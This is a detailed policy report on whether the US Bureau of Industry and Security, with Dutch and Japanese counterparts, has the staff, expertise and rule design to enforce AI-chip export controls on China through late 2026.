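# State capacity of export control agencies to enforce semiconductor restrictions

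## What the chip controls demand and who enforces them

Export controls are laws that restrict what firms may send abroad, to whom and for what purpose. Governments have long applied them to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to deny China the most powerful computing chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a part of the US Commerce Department with a few hundred employees, writes these restrictions, issues the licences and investigates breaches. The Netherlands and Japan are also important because firms in these two allied countries build much of the world's chipmaking machinery. A Dutch customs office called the CDIU handles licence applications in the Netherlands, while Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) both writes the controls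 and decides on licences.

### What is controlled, and why

US rules classify any processor above a set threshold of computing power as an advanced AI chip. Exporters need a licence to send one to certain destinations. An export licence is official permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer for a named use, often with conditions. Controls on chipmaking equipment, such as the lithography systems that print circuit patterns onto silicon, take longer to have an effect than controls on chips because they limit what a country can produce for itself some years later. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to some remote access to computing power. Rules about shipments had not covered Chinese companies that rent time on chips in foreign data centres, because nothing is shipped to them.

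The stated purpose is military. In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), officials describe the aim as limiting China's ability to obtain technologies that would modernise its armed forces. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the newest rule, they name more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers of advanced AI models. (That text uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI", as a recent executive order requires.)

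The controls also cover civilian buyers. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes this to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which ties commercial technology firms so closely to the armed forces that controls on the military alone would not work. Covering civilian buyers makes enforcement much harder. Instead of tracking a limited set of military organisations, officials have to find out who owns and who uses large stocks of AI chips anywhere in the world, because the controls follow Chinese companies wherever they operate.

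### One shipment, from chip maker to data centre

US export controls can apply to AI chips that an American company designs and a contract manufacturer in Taiwan produces, even if the chips never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. Since January 2025, chip fabricators and packaging firms have also had to vet the designers they work for, because a Chinese designer could otherwise order advanced chips through a company in a third country.

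A server builder then mounts the chips in computers and sells those to a data centre operator in, say, Malaysia. If the operator or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, the seller needs a licence, even though the servers will be in Malaysia. That requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, the seller has also needed a licence for sales to Malaysian or French operators in Malaysia, because the country itself is now a licensed destination. Operators with an American parent are exempt if the seller files reports.

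The controls still apply after the servers arrive. If the operator sells them to someone in another country, that is a re-export and may need its own licence, as may a sale within Malaysia. Renting out the servers can also require a licence. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the new rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the operator needs one once it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, even if it had different customers when the servers arrived. That amount corresponds to roughly 570 of the strongest chips that BIS will consider for sale to China, which is not a large data centre.

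Diversion means moving a controlled item to a forbidden buyer, place or use, whether by smuggling or by deceit about the end user. It can happen at every hand-over in this chain. A chip designer can hide its owners from the manufacturer, or a shell company can pose as the data centre. Servers can also be shipped onward with false papers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore has investigated Megaspeed, a local computing provider, over "potential false declarations" about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

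Some breaches result from legal error rather than smuggling. *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, describes how Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after the US government blacklisted one of its customers. The company's compliance staff applied the wrong legal test and concluded that the machines were now foreign goods, so the company re-exported them without licences. It settled in February 2026.

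BIS learns little about goods once they are abroad unless someone inspects them. It posts a small number of export control officers overseas to work with local authorities and carry out end-use checks, which are official visits to foreign buyers to see whether the goods are where they should be and are being used as declared. An officer in a server hall can count machines and compare serial numbers, but can't tell from the hardware who is logged in from another country. Enforcing the remote access rule therefore depends on the operator's customer and ownership records.

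### The rules since October 2022

BIS issued the first version of the controls on 7 October 2022, covering both advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. This version relied heavily on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that this was a mistake because manufacturers could understate the speed or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust afterwards. BIS revised the controls a year later, with effect from 17 November 2023.

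In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* changed the controls on chipmaking equipment and on products made abroad. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, the same package exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that had aligned their own controls with American policy. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence.

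BIS published the next large step, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have sorted the whole world into three tiers for chip licences. The Trump administration tightened limits on some companies' AI chips that April, but in May BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026, so for eighteen months the rule stayed in the regulations while the agency told exporters to disregard it. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in that period about which parts still applied.

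BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, loosened the controls. Officials now decide case by case whether exporters may send China Nvidia's H200, a strong but no longer leading chip, and equivalent or weaker models. Previously they presumed denial. The exporter must certify, among many other things, that China will receive no more than half as many units as American customers have received. The change covers only shipments from the United States to buyers inside China. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

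The trade that followed was brief. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 of the chips. By November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia had stopped shipping, after licensed sales of $2.4 billion in its third quarter, although the US still permitted the sales.

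On 16 November 2026 BIS released the rule on remote access, which took effect three days later. Besides the controls on data centres and Malaysia already described, the rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Transaction | US rule |
|---|---|
| AI chips stronger than the H200 class, to China | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
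| H200 class and below, from the US to China | Licence needed; BIS decides case by case, with conditions |
| AI chips to a Chinese-owned company in a third country | Licence needed; BIS presumes refusal |
| AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence needed, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports |
| Large-scale computing power for Chinese companies from a foreign data centre | Licence needed, with case-by-case review; existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to get one; online retail and social media recommendation systems are exempt |
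| Chipmaking equipment for advanced chip factories in China | Licence needed; the Netherlands and Japan apply controls of their own |

### State capacity, political will and rule design

Whether these rules work depends partly on state capacity, meaning here an agency's ability to carry out a rule it is given. Capacity has five parts: staff, technical expertise, a manageable workload, access to intelligence, and working relations with other departments. The best evidence on most of these comes from *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

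Staff means employees on board rather than funded positions, about 9 percent of which GAO found vacant at BIS at the end of fiscal year 2024. Expertise is a separate matter, since a fully staffed office may still have nobody who can tell whether a chip's performance matches its paperwork. For the H200 sales, BIS relies on outside expertise by requiring independent American laboratories to test samples before the chips leave the country. Workload depends on everything else the same people do. BIS took over export licensing for many firearms from the State Department in 2020 and a wave of Russia controls in 2022, so its officials divide their time between chip cases, firearms licenses and Russian front companies.

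GAO complained that information about licence applicants was spread across several classified and unclassified systems, and that the other departments that review applications could not readily access all of it. Officials from those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed licence conditions they had agreed on without consulting them. BIS replied that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. Even if BIS was right each time, reviewers who discover such changes afterwards have less reason to put effort into future conditions.

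Enforcement can be weak for reasons that hiring more staff would not fix, such as a lack of political will. Entity List restrictions traditionally apply only to the organisations that the list names, so an unlisted subsidiary can go on buying. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. Within two months it suspended the rule because of trade negotiations with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027.

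Rule design is another cause, most plainly in cloud computing. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the problem to a January 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not subject to BIS regulations. On Wiley's reading, even with full knowledge of a Chinese laboratory's rented servers in Malaysia, investigators would generally have had no violation to pursue until November 2026. BIS now takes a stricter view of some earlier arrangements, a view Morrison Foerster calls contestable. Companies have used the gap, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes remote access as the "path of least resistance" for those that cannot buy the chips.

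A rough way to separate the causes is to ask whether more and better-informed staff would have changed the outcome. They would not have for the Affiliates Rule or for cloud rentals. Other cases are less clear. Miller & Chevalier report that BIS processed licences more slowly on average between early 2025 and mid-2026, amid heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown, which looks like a shortage of capacity. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals of those chips. If both accounts are right, how long an application waits depends on its priority as well as on the number of staff processing applications.

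### The tasks and the departments

Enforcement begins with writing a rule that officials can check. BIS and its partner departments then use licences to decide who may buy and on what conditions. Officials look for signs of diversion in trade data, tips and intelligence, and inspect buyers abroad. When they find a violation, they investigate it and seek penalties. They can also blacklist foreign buyers beyond the reach of American courts. The order varies, since BIS makes some end-use checks before it grants a licence and others after the goods have shipped. Mistakes at one step also cause problems at later ones. For example, officials can easily write a licence condition that inspectors cannot verify.

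The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does most of the work of administering and enforcing the chip controls, but the State, Defense and Energy departments each make an independent recommendation on licence applications. Disagreements go to more senior officials.

| Department | Part in the chip controls |
|---|---|
| Commerce | Through BIS, writes rules, issues licences, checks buyers, investigates violations and maintains the Entity List |
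| State | Reviews licence applications for foreign policy risks; runs the separate controls on arms exports |
| Defense | Reviews licence applications for military risks |
| Energy | Reviews licence applications, with particular knowledge of nuclear technology |
| Justice | Prosecutes criminal violations |
| Homeland Security | Inspects outgoing cargo through its customs officers and investigates smuggling |

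The table omits the Treasury, which has no regular part in these tasks. However, BIS (2026) announced the remote access rule as the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, with BIS responsible for enforcing it.

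## Staff and money: how large the US agency is and how many people the work needs

BIS has fewer people for this work than one would expect from its budget figures. In September 2024, at the end of fiscal year 2024, Congress was funding 585 positions and about 533 people worked at the bureau. By spring 2026, staff had fallen to about 430. That spring, the Trump administration asked Congress to fund 1,077 positions.

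### Growth since 2013, almost none of it in licensing

According to GAO, BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in 2024, and its annual budget roughly doubled to $191 million, a 52 percent rise after inflation. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office set up to keep risky foreign technology, such as Chinese software in cars, out of American supply chains. That work is separate from export controls. The enforcement unit grew from 171 positions to 247, while Export Administration, which writes the rules and handles licence applications, went from 217 to 218.

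The unit's workload grew. BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in fiscal 2023, up 53 percent from 24,782 in 2013, and its yearly additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465. Companies sent in a third fewer requests to classify their products under the rules, but licence applications per funded post in Export Administration still rose from about 114 a year to about 174. These counts don't show whether the staff became more efficient, took less care over each application or received simpler ones.

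### What the administration requested and what Congress paid

In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget. The Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee and its senior Democrat signed a letter challenging the decision, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Two months later the administration asked for the largest increase in the bureau's history. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*, BIS sought $303 million and 830 positions.

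A House committee matched that sum (Export Compliance Daily, *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS*, 2025), but the Senate committee proposed only $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million, according to trade lawyer Torres's (2026) analysis of the following year's request. Enforcement received about $36 million of the $44 million increase.

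For fiscal 2027, the administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for the agency. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026), a trade law firm, lists the main items: 290 more enforcement agents, 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases, 38 specialised engineers and 40 export control officers abroad. Another 40 positions would go to Section 232 investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security and can lead to tariffs.

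The 1,077 positions in the FY 2027 budget request are the proposed total for BIS, although some legal commentary describes them as additional. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, for example, refers to "the addition of 1,077 full-time employee positions". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669 and that Export Administration would gain 38 technical posts (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). With the 40 posts for Section 232, the increase comes to 448. That leaves about 630 existing positions, which is plausible for a bureau that had 585 in 2024 and has since added enforcement posts. If all 1,077 were new, BIS would end up with around 1,700.

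| Fiscal year | Budget | Funded positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | about $94 million | 403 |
| 2024 | $191 million | 585 |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | 830 |
| 2026, enacted | $235 million | about 630 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | 1,077 |
| 2027, temporary funding to 11 December | $235 million a year | about 630 |

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the 2027 budget. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill in May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would give BIS the full $450 million and let it keep $180 million of that until it is spent, which would help if hiring ran late.

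None of the year's twelve spending bills has become law. Congress instead passed a stopgap that funds agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which follows the federal budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026) limits the money to activities that agencies already carried out in 2026, so it does not pay for the expansion. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that another stopgap is the most likely outcome and quotes a senator who expects it to last until February or March.

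### Who has left since January 2025

Even the 630 existing positions are far from full. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, an April 2026 Bloomberg article that ran in Transport Topics, cites federal personnel data showing that BIS's head count had fallen by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. That fits GAO's figures, since 101 is 19 percent of about 533. BIS would therefore have about 430 employees and close to 200 empty funded posts, though some of those posts were new.

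Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, gave a similar figure for the whole Commerce Department in a July letter to the department, writing that it had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff. Most of the department's employees work for other agencies, such as the weather service and the Census Bureau, so the figure is a poor measure of staff losses in export controls. Warren also asked how many people have left BIS. For comparison, GAO found that the combined workforce of 22 large federal agencies shrank by just over 11 percent between December 2024 and January 2026.

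The losses in Export Administration were concentrated among experienced people. Bloomberg compared staff profiles and the agency's website over time and found that nearly a fifth of the unit's 218 employees had left, including the director responsible for semiconductor licensing. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior roles had changed hands since the start of 2025. At least 13 officials at director level or above had left, nine of them after a decade or more at the bureau. Sources told Bloomberg that at least 15 licensing officers had also left, and that an office for working with allied governments on export controls was empty.

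Investigations seem to have suffered less, at least early on. Lawyers said in Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025) that the departures had not necessarily reduced enforcement activity.

People disagree about why the staff left. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat on the House committee that oversees BIS, blames leaders who distrust and sideline career officials. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked after Trump took office. Both accounts describe conflict with the leadership, and Congress had not cut the posts, so the staff shortage comes at least partly from the leadership's choices.

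Replacing the staff who left will be slow. The government-wide hiring freeze of 2025 does not fully explain the shortfall, since it exempted national security positions, among others, according to GAO. BIS aimed to add 100 people by July 2026, which would have restored roughly the 2024 head count. Growing from 430 to 1,077 people would take about 650 hires, plus replacements for anyone who left in the meantime.

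Pay and training probably matter more for engineers than for agents. Chip companies want the same engineers and can usually pay them more than the government does. BIS has budgeted about $308,000 for each new engineering post and about $485,000 for each new enforcement post, but these sums cover equipment, office space and other costs as well as salaries. In its 2026 request, BIS assumed that 226 new enforcement posts would provide only 176 full-time years of work, presumably because recruits would arrive during the year. Kessler did not estimate in his testimony how long it would take to recruit and train 370 more enforcement staff.

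### The missing workforce plan

GAO found that BIS has no long-term plan for how many staff it needs. The bureau's last plan, made in 2016, estimated how often staff performed each task and how long each task took. It was meant to guide hiring from fiscal 2018 to 2022, but BIS did not mention it in budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials couldn't tell GAO what happened to the plan because the employees who had worked on it had left.

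BIS told GAO that it plans year by year, and that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discourages longer forecasts. This concern has some basis, since within two years the bureau had $20 million withheld, received about two-fifths of the increase it asked for, and then began a year on temporary funding. But an agency also uses a plan to show Congress that its request is justified. Although BIS said it had used a staffing model for an internal assessment in March 2024, the material it gave GAO did not include the model.

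Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendation that BIS develop a long-term plan, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not intend to respond further to any of the audit's four recommendations. All four remain open. A few months later, the department requested 1,077 positions.

In its 2026 request, BIS put its agents' average workload at 23 cases each in one place and 26 in another. As a benchmark, it used agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, who typically handle 6 to 10. BIS argued that 193 more agents would bring its average into that range. This is roughly right, since about 150 investigators with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases in total, which would be about ten each for 343 investigators. Reaching six would take 575 investigators. The calculation assumes that the number of cases stays fixed, although more agents would presumably open more investigations.

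### How many licensing officers does the work need?

A simple formula gives a first estimate for licensing:

officers needed = applications per year × hours per application ÷ working hours per officer per year

BIS processed 30,500 applications in fiscal 2025, according to the annual report that Warren cites. Assuming that each application takes an officer 6 hours and that an officer works 1,700 hours a year after holidays and leave, BIS needs 30,500 × 6 ÷ 1,700, or about 108 officers, to process that many. The table changes one input at a time.

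| Case | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| Starting case: 30,500 applications, 6 hours each, 1,700 working hours | 108 |
| 3 hours per application | 54 |
| 10 hours per application | 179 |
| 37,943 applications, as in fiscal 2023 | 134 |
| 1,460 working hours, after a six-week government shutdown | 125 |

The number of officers needed depends most on the hours spent per application, because each extra hour adds about 18 officers. GAO found that BIS's workload figures count applications and inspections but not the time they take.

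An average also hides the difference between easy and difficult cases. Suppose 95 percent of applications take 4 hours and 5 percent take 40, because the officer has to study a chip's specifications and trace the buyer's owners. The average is 5.8 hours, and BIS needs about 104 officers. If the difficult share rises to 10 percent, BIS needs about 136 officers for the same number of applications. New chip rules can therefore create a staff shortage that doesn't show up in yearly application totals.

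Under the starting assumptions, losing 15 licensing officers would reduce capacity by 4,250 applications a year, about 14 percent of the total. If their replacements worked at half speed in their first year, BIS would recover only half of that capacity, and less after accounting for the time experienced colleagues spent training them.

Export Administration's 218 positions also cover writing regulations, investigating imports, reviewing foreign investments and supporting criminal cases, so the estimate of 108 officers does not show that the unit has people to spare. The estimate also leaves out reviewers at the State, Defense and Energy departments. It counts only the 30,500 applications that BIS finished, so the real need was higher if more came in than BIS could handle.

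### Agents or licensing staff

About 83 percent of the increase requested for 2027 would go to the enforcement unit and about 5 percent to Export Administration's new engineers. *More Guards, No Guides*, by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm whose clients include exporters, criticises this emphasis on enforcement over support for licensing. Powers (2026) likewise writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department stresses enforcement and engages less with industry. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that staff cuts also weaken the bureau's ability to draft rules and foresee their side effects.

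Kessler argues for more agents by saying that penalties used to be so small that companies treated them as a cost of doing business, and that his investigators now have more leads than they can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, has urged Congress to approve the whole increase. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that the new agents would pay for themselves, telling a House subcommittee that fines bring in far more than agents cost (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026).

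Fines vary too much to forecast how much revenue new agents would bring in, so deterrence is a better argument for hiring them. BIS calculates that each special agent has generated an average of $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012, but a few very large cases raise the average, including a $1.19 billion penalty against the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. In the last fiscal year before the 2026 request, civil penalties and criminal fines totaled about $11.5 million, or less than $80,000 per investigator. Penalties then rose to $324 million in 2025, while the bureau was losing staff.

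The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* also uses the licensing workload to argue for the larger budget requested for 2026, noting that 218 people in Export Administration have to review more than 30,000 applications a year. But only 19 of the 245 positions in that request were for Export Administration, mainly to support investigations.

BIS's answer to the licensing load is to require fewer licences and concentrate on risky transactions. If it dropped the easiest fifth of its applications, and each took 2 hours, it would save only about 7 of its 108 officers. More licensing staff might not clear the queue either. Several people told Bloomberg that Kessler insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, although a person familiar with the bureau's operations denied that tighter control had caused a backlog.

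Investigations also need the engineers. A technical specialist has to determine that an item needed a licence before a prosecutor can charge someone with exporting it illegally, and may have to testify to that in court. In 2025 BIS had 33 technical staff doing this for about 150 investigators, roughly one for every five. Adding 19 technical staff and 193 agents would have changed the ratio to about one for every seven, though BIS said it would stay similar. The 2027 request has 38 engineers for 290 agents, or one for almost eight.

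## Writing rules that can be enforced

BIS needs engineers when it writes chip rules, well before any investigation starts, because the rules must express concerns about military AI as numerical limits that exporters can calculate and officials can check. In 2022 BIS set limits that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, got around within weeks.

### How the rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Multiplying by it keeps the score the same across number formats. Nvidia's H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or twice as many 8-bit ones, and its TPP is 15,832 either way.

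Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. It stops a manufacturer from escaping the controls by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same density as the whole chip, about 19.

Under the 2023 rules, BIS puts a data-centre chip in the strongest controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A weaker class begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The table applies the formulas to Nvidia's published specifications.

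| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Strongest |
| H100 and H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Strongest |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below both |

Even this simple arithmetic can go wrong. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice the figure in the table, because Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip many calculations involving zeros. BIS counts the speed without that shortcut. A licensing officer who used the data sheet's number would get a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was too powerful for BIS to consider allowing its sale to China.

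### The 2022 bandwidth limit and the chips that avoided it

The first version of the rules required a licence for a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition made sense because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and those chips must constantly share results.

But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one. It sold Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, an H100 with links slowed from 900 to 400. The H800 kept the H100's TPP of 15,832, more than three times the limit.

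Slower links handicapped Chinese companies less than BIS had hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using custom software to reduce the traffic between them. CSIS also faults BIS for underestimating, in the 2022 rule, how much companies could do with many weaker chips, even if the method was inefficient. Some Chinese companies didn't need the redesigned chips. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a blacklisted speech recognition company, rented access to A100s through cloud providers.

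Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that BIS's October 2023 revision dropped the bandwidth test for identifying restricted chips and added performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose total processing performance is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold and whose performance density is just below the 3.2 threshold. The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which helps it run trained models, a task in which the chip spends much of its time reading from memory. In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20.

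In 2022, BIS needed someone who knew how cheaply Nvidia could slow a chip's links without redesigning the rest of it, and someone who had trained large models and could judge how far software would make up for the slower links. These skills come from different careers, and chip companies and AI laboratories compete for people from both. An engineer who could only check specifications would not have helped, because the A800 complied with the rule as written. More inspectors would not have helped either, because Nvidia's sales were legal until BIS changed the rule.

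### The January 2026 thresholds

BIS limited the H200 class to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as another example, only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 gigabytes a second. Officials seem to have set the limits to fit existing products. The policy also covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit under the limits would not qualify.

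The drafting is more careful than in 2022. Exporters have to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. They also have to count all bandwidth between the chip and its memory under either the memory or the interconnect figure, so a designer can't relabel a connection to keep it out of both.

BIS also gets evidence from the independent laboratory tests it requires before export, since each laboratory must choose the sample itself. A weakness is that the exporter picks and pays the laboratory, although BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time.

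The certification that China will receive no more than half as much computing power as American customers is harder to check. Export filings show how much went to China, but BIS depends largely on the company's own records for sales inside the United States. Officials probably also underestimated the paperwork. They expected 100 more applications a year, taking applicants 28.3 more hours in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Each one has to include sales data, a security plan and a list of certain remote users.

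### Did Chinese subsidiaries need a licence?

A 2026 dispute concerned BIS's November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The requirement was originally in section 744.23 of the export regulations. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the provisions covering the strongest chips to section 742.6, where they became part of a new worldwide licence requirement. The text stayed there after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

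A distributor in Singapore that wanted to sell Nvidia's best chips to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, would have needed a licence under section 742.6. BIS had said that it would not enforce that section's worldwide requirement, so the distributor would have had to work out whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the parent-company test. The test was older than the Diffusion Rule, but for the strongest chips it now existed only in a paragraph that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten.

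According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May 2026, alleging that Chinese companies could now buy the most advanced chips without restriction. On Sunday 31 May, BIS published about a page of guidance. BIS wrote that the requirement had applied all along because it predated the Diffusion Rule, and that the promise not to enforce covered only buyers without a parent in China or another embargoed country. It added that genuine data centre operators could, until further notice, keep using and servicing the chips they already had.

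The guidance did not settle the matter inside the administration. According to Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, officials argued for a week over whether their own policy had accidentally opened a gap, and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. The article says the gap lasted nearly 18 months, but the guidance came only about a year after the non-enforcement announcement. Lawyers were more cautious. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) concludes that the 2023 requirement remained in force and that the guidance closed an "ambiguity". Holland & Knight (2026) also traces exporters' questions to the move from one section to the other.

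Both groups of officials may have been partly right. BIS never repealed the requirement, so it probably remained law. But criminal prosecutors must prove that the exporter broke the law wilfully, and a public promise not to enforce a section of the regulations is good evidence for the defence. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving intent, though it would be awkward to fine a company for a misunderstanding the agency caused.

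One more sentence in the May 2025 announcement would have prevented these problems, but writing it required someone who knew the regulations well enough to see what else was in the paragraph. BIS may have lacked such a person, or its leaders may not have consulted one before making the announcement.

### Who would notice a breach of the remote access rule?

The November 2026 rule regulates hardware in order to limit a service. When a foreign data centre starts renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which needs a licence. BIS regulates the chips because its authority over remote access is uncertain. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a bill, which the House passed in January 2026, that would grant that authority. The rule does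 not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in American data centres, because those chips are never exported.

The table sets out the main duties and who would hold the evidence of a breach.

| Duty | Who holds the evidence | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence to ship to Malaysia and the four other added countries | US government | Destination in the export filing |
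| Report shipments to American-owned buyers there | Exporter and US government | Reports, which BIS can compare with export filings |
| Get a licence if the seller knows the data centre will serve Chinese companies above the limit | Seller and data centre | Emails, sales plans, customer lists |
| Get a licence if the data centre begins to do so later | Data centre | Contracts, bills, usage logs |
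| Check customers for Chinese ownership or control | Seller, chip factory or data centre | Company registers, ownership papers |
| Get a licence to continue existing services | Data centre | Contracts from before 19 November 2026 |
| Treat an unvetted designer's advanced chips as controlled | Chip factory or packaging firm | Design files, transistor counts |

BIS can check compliance with the first two duties largely from its own offices. Someone who lies about the destination can still defeat these checks, but BIS has a government record to compare with other records. For most of the other duties, the company that owes the duty also holds the evidence and is often abroad.

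The limit on computing power is 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator can reach it at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which are sites that share resources and balance work as one system. To enforce the rule on linked sites, an investigator would need network diagrams and an engineer who could tell whether two sites worked as one. An operator might also split its Chinese customers between sites and keep those sites separate. If BIS counts only by data centre, a Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H200s from each of three unrelated operators without any of them needing a licence or necessarily knowing about the others.

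The exemption for recommendation systems at online shops and social media companies may be even harder to police. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs very large recommendation systems and also trains advanced AI models, and it could use the same chips for both. The operator could look for the long, synchronised runs typical of training a large language model, but companies also train recommendation systems, and a cloud provider may have promised its customers not to examine their work. BIS would have to ask for detailed usage logs and have someone interpret them.

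Operators of existing services must apply by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS will know who applied, but it will need other sources to find those that should have applied and didn't. These include former employees, competitors, intelligence, and the Chinese companies themselves, which sometimes disclose what hardware they used to train a model. The threat has much less force against operators that already have all the servers they need than against those that want to buy more American chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, but carrying that out against Malaysia or Brazil would be a political decision.

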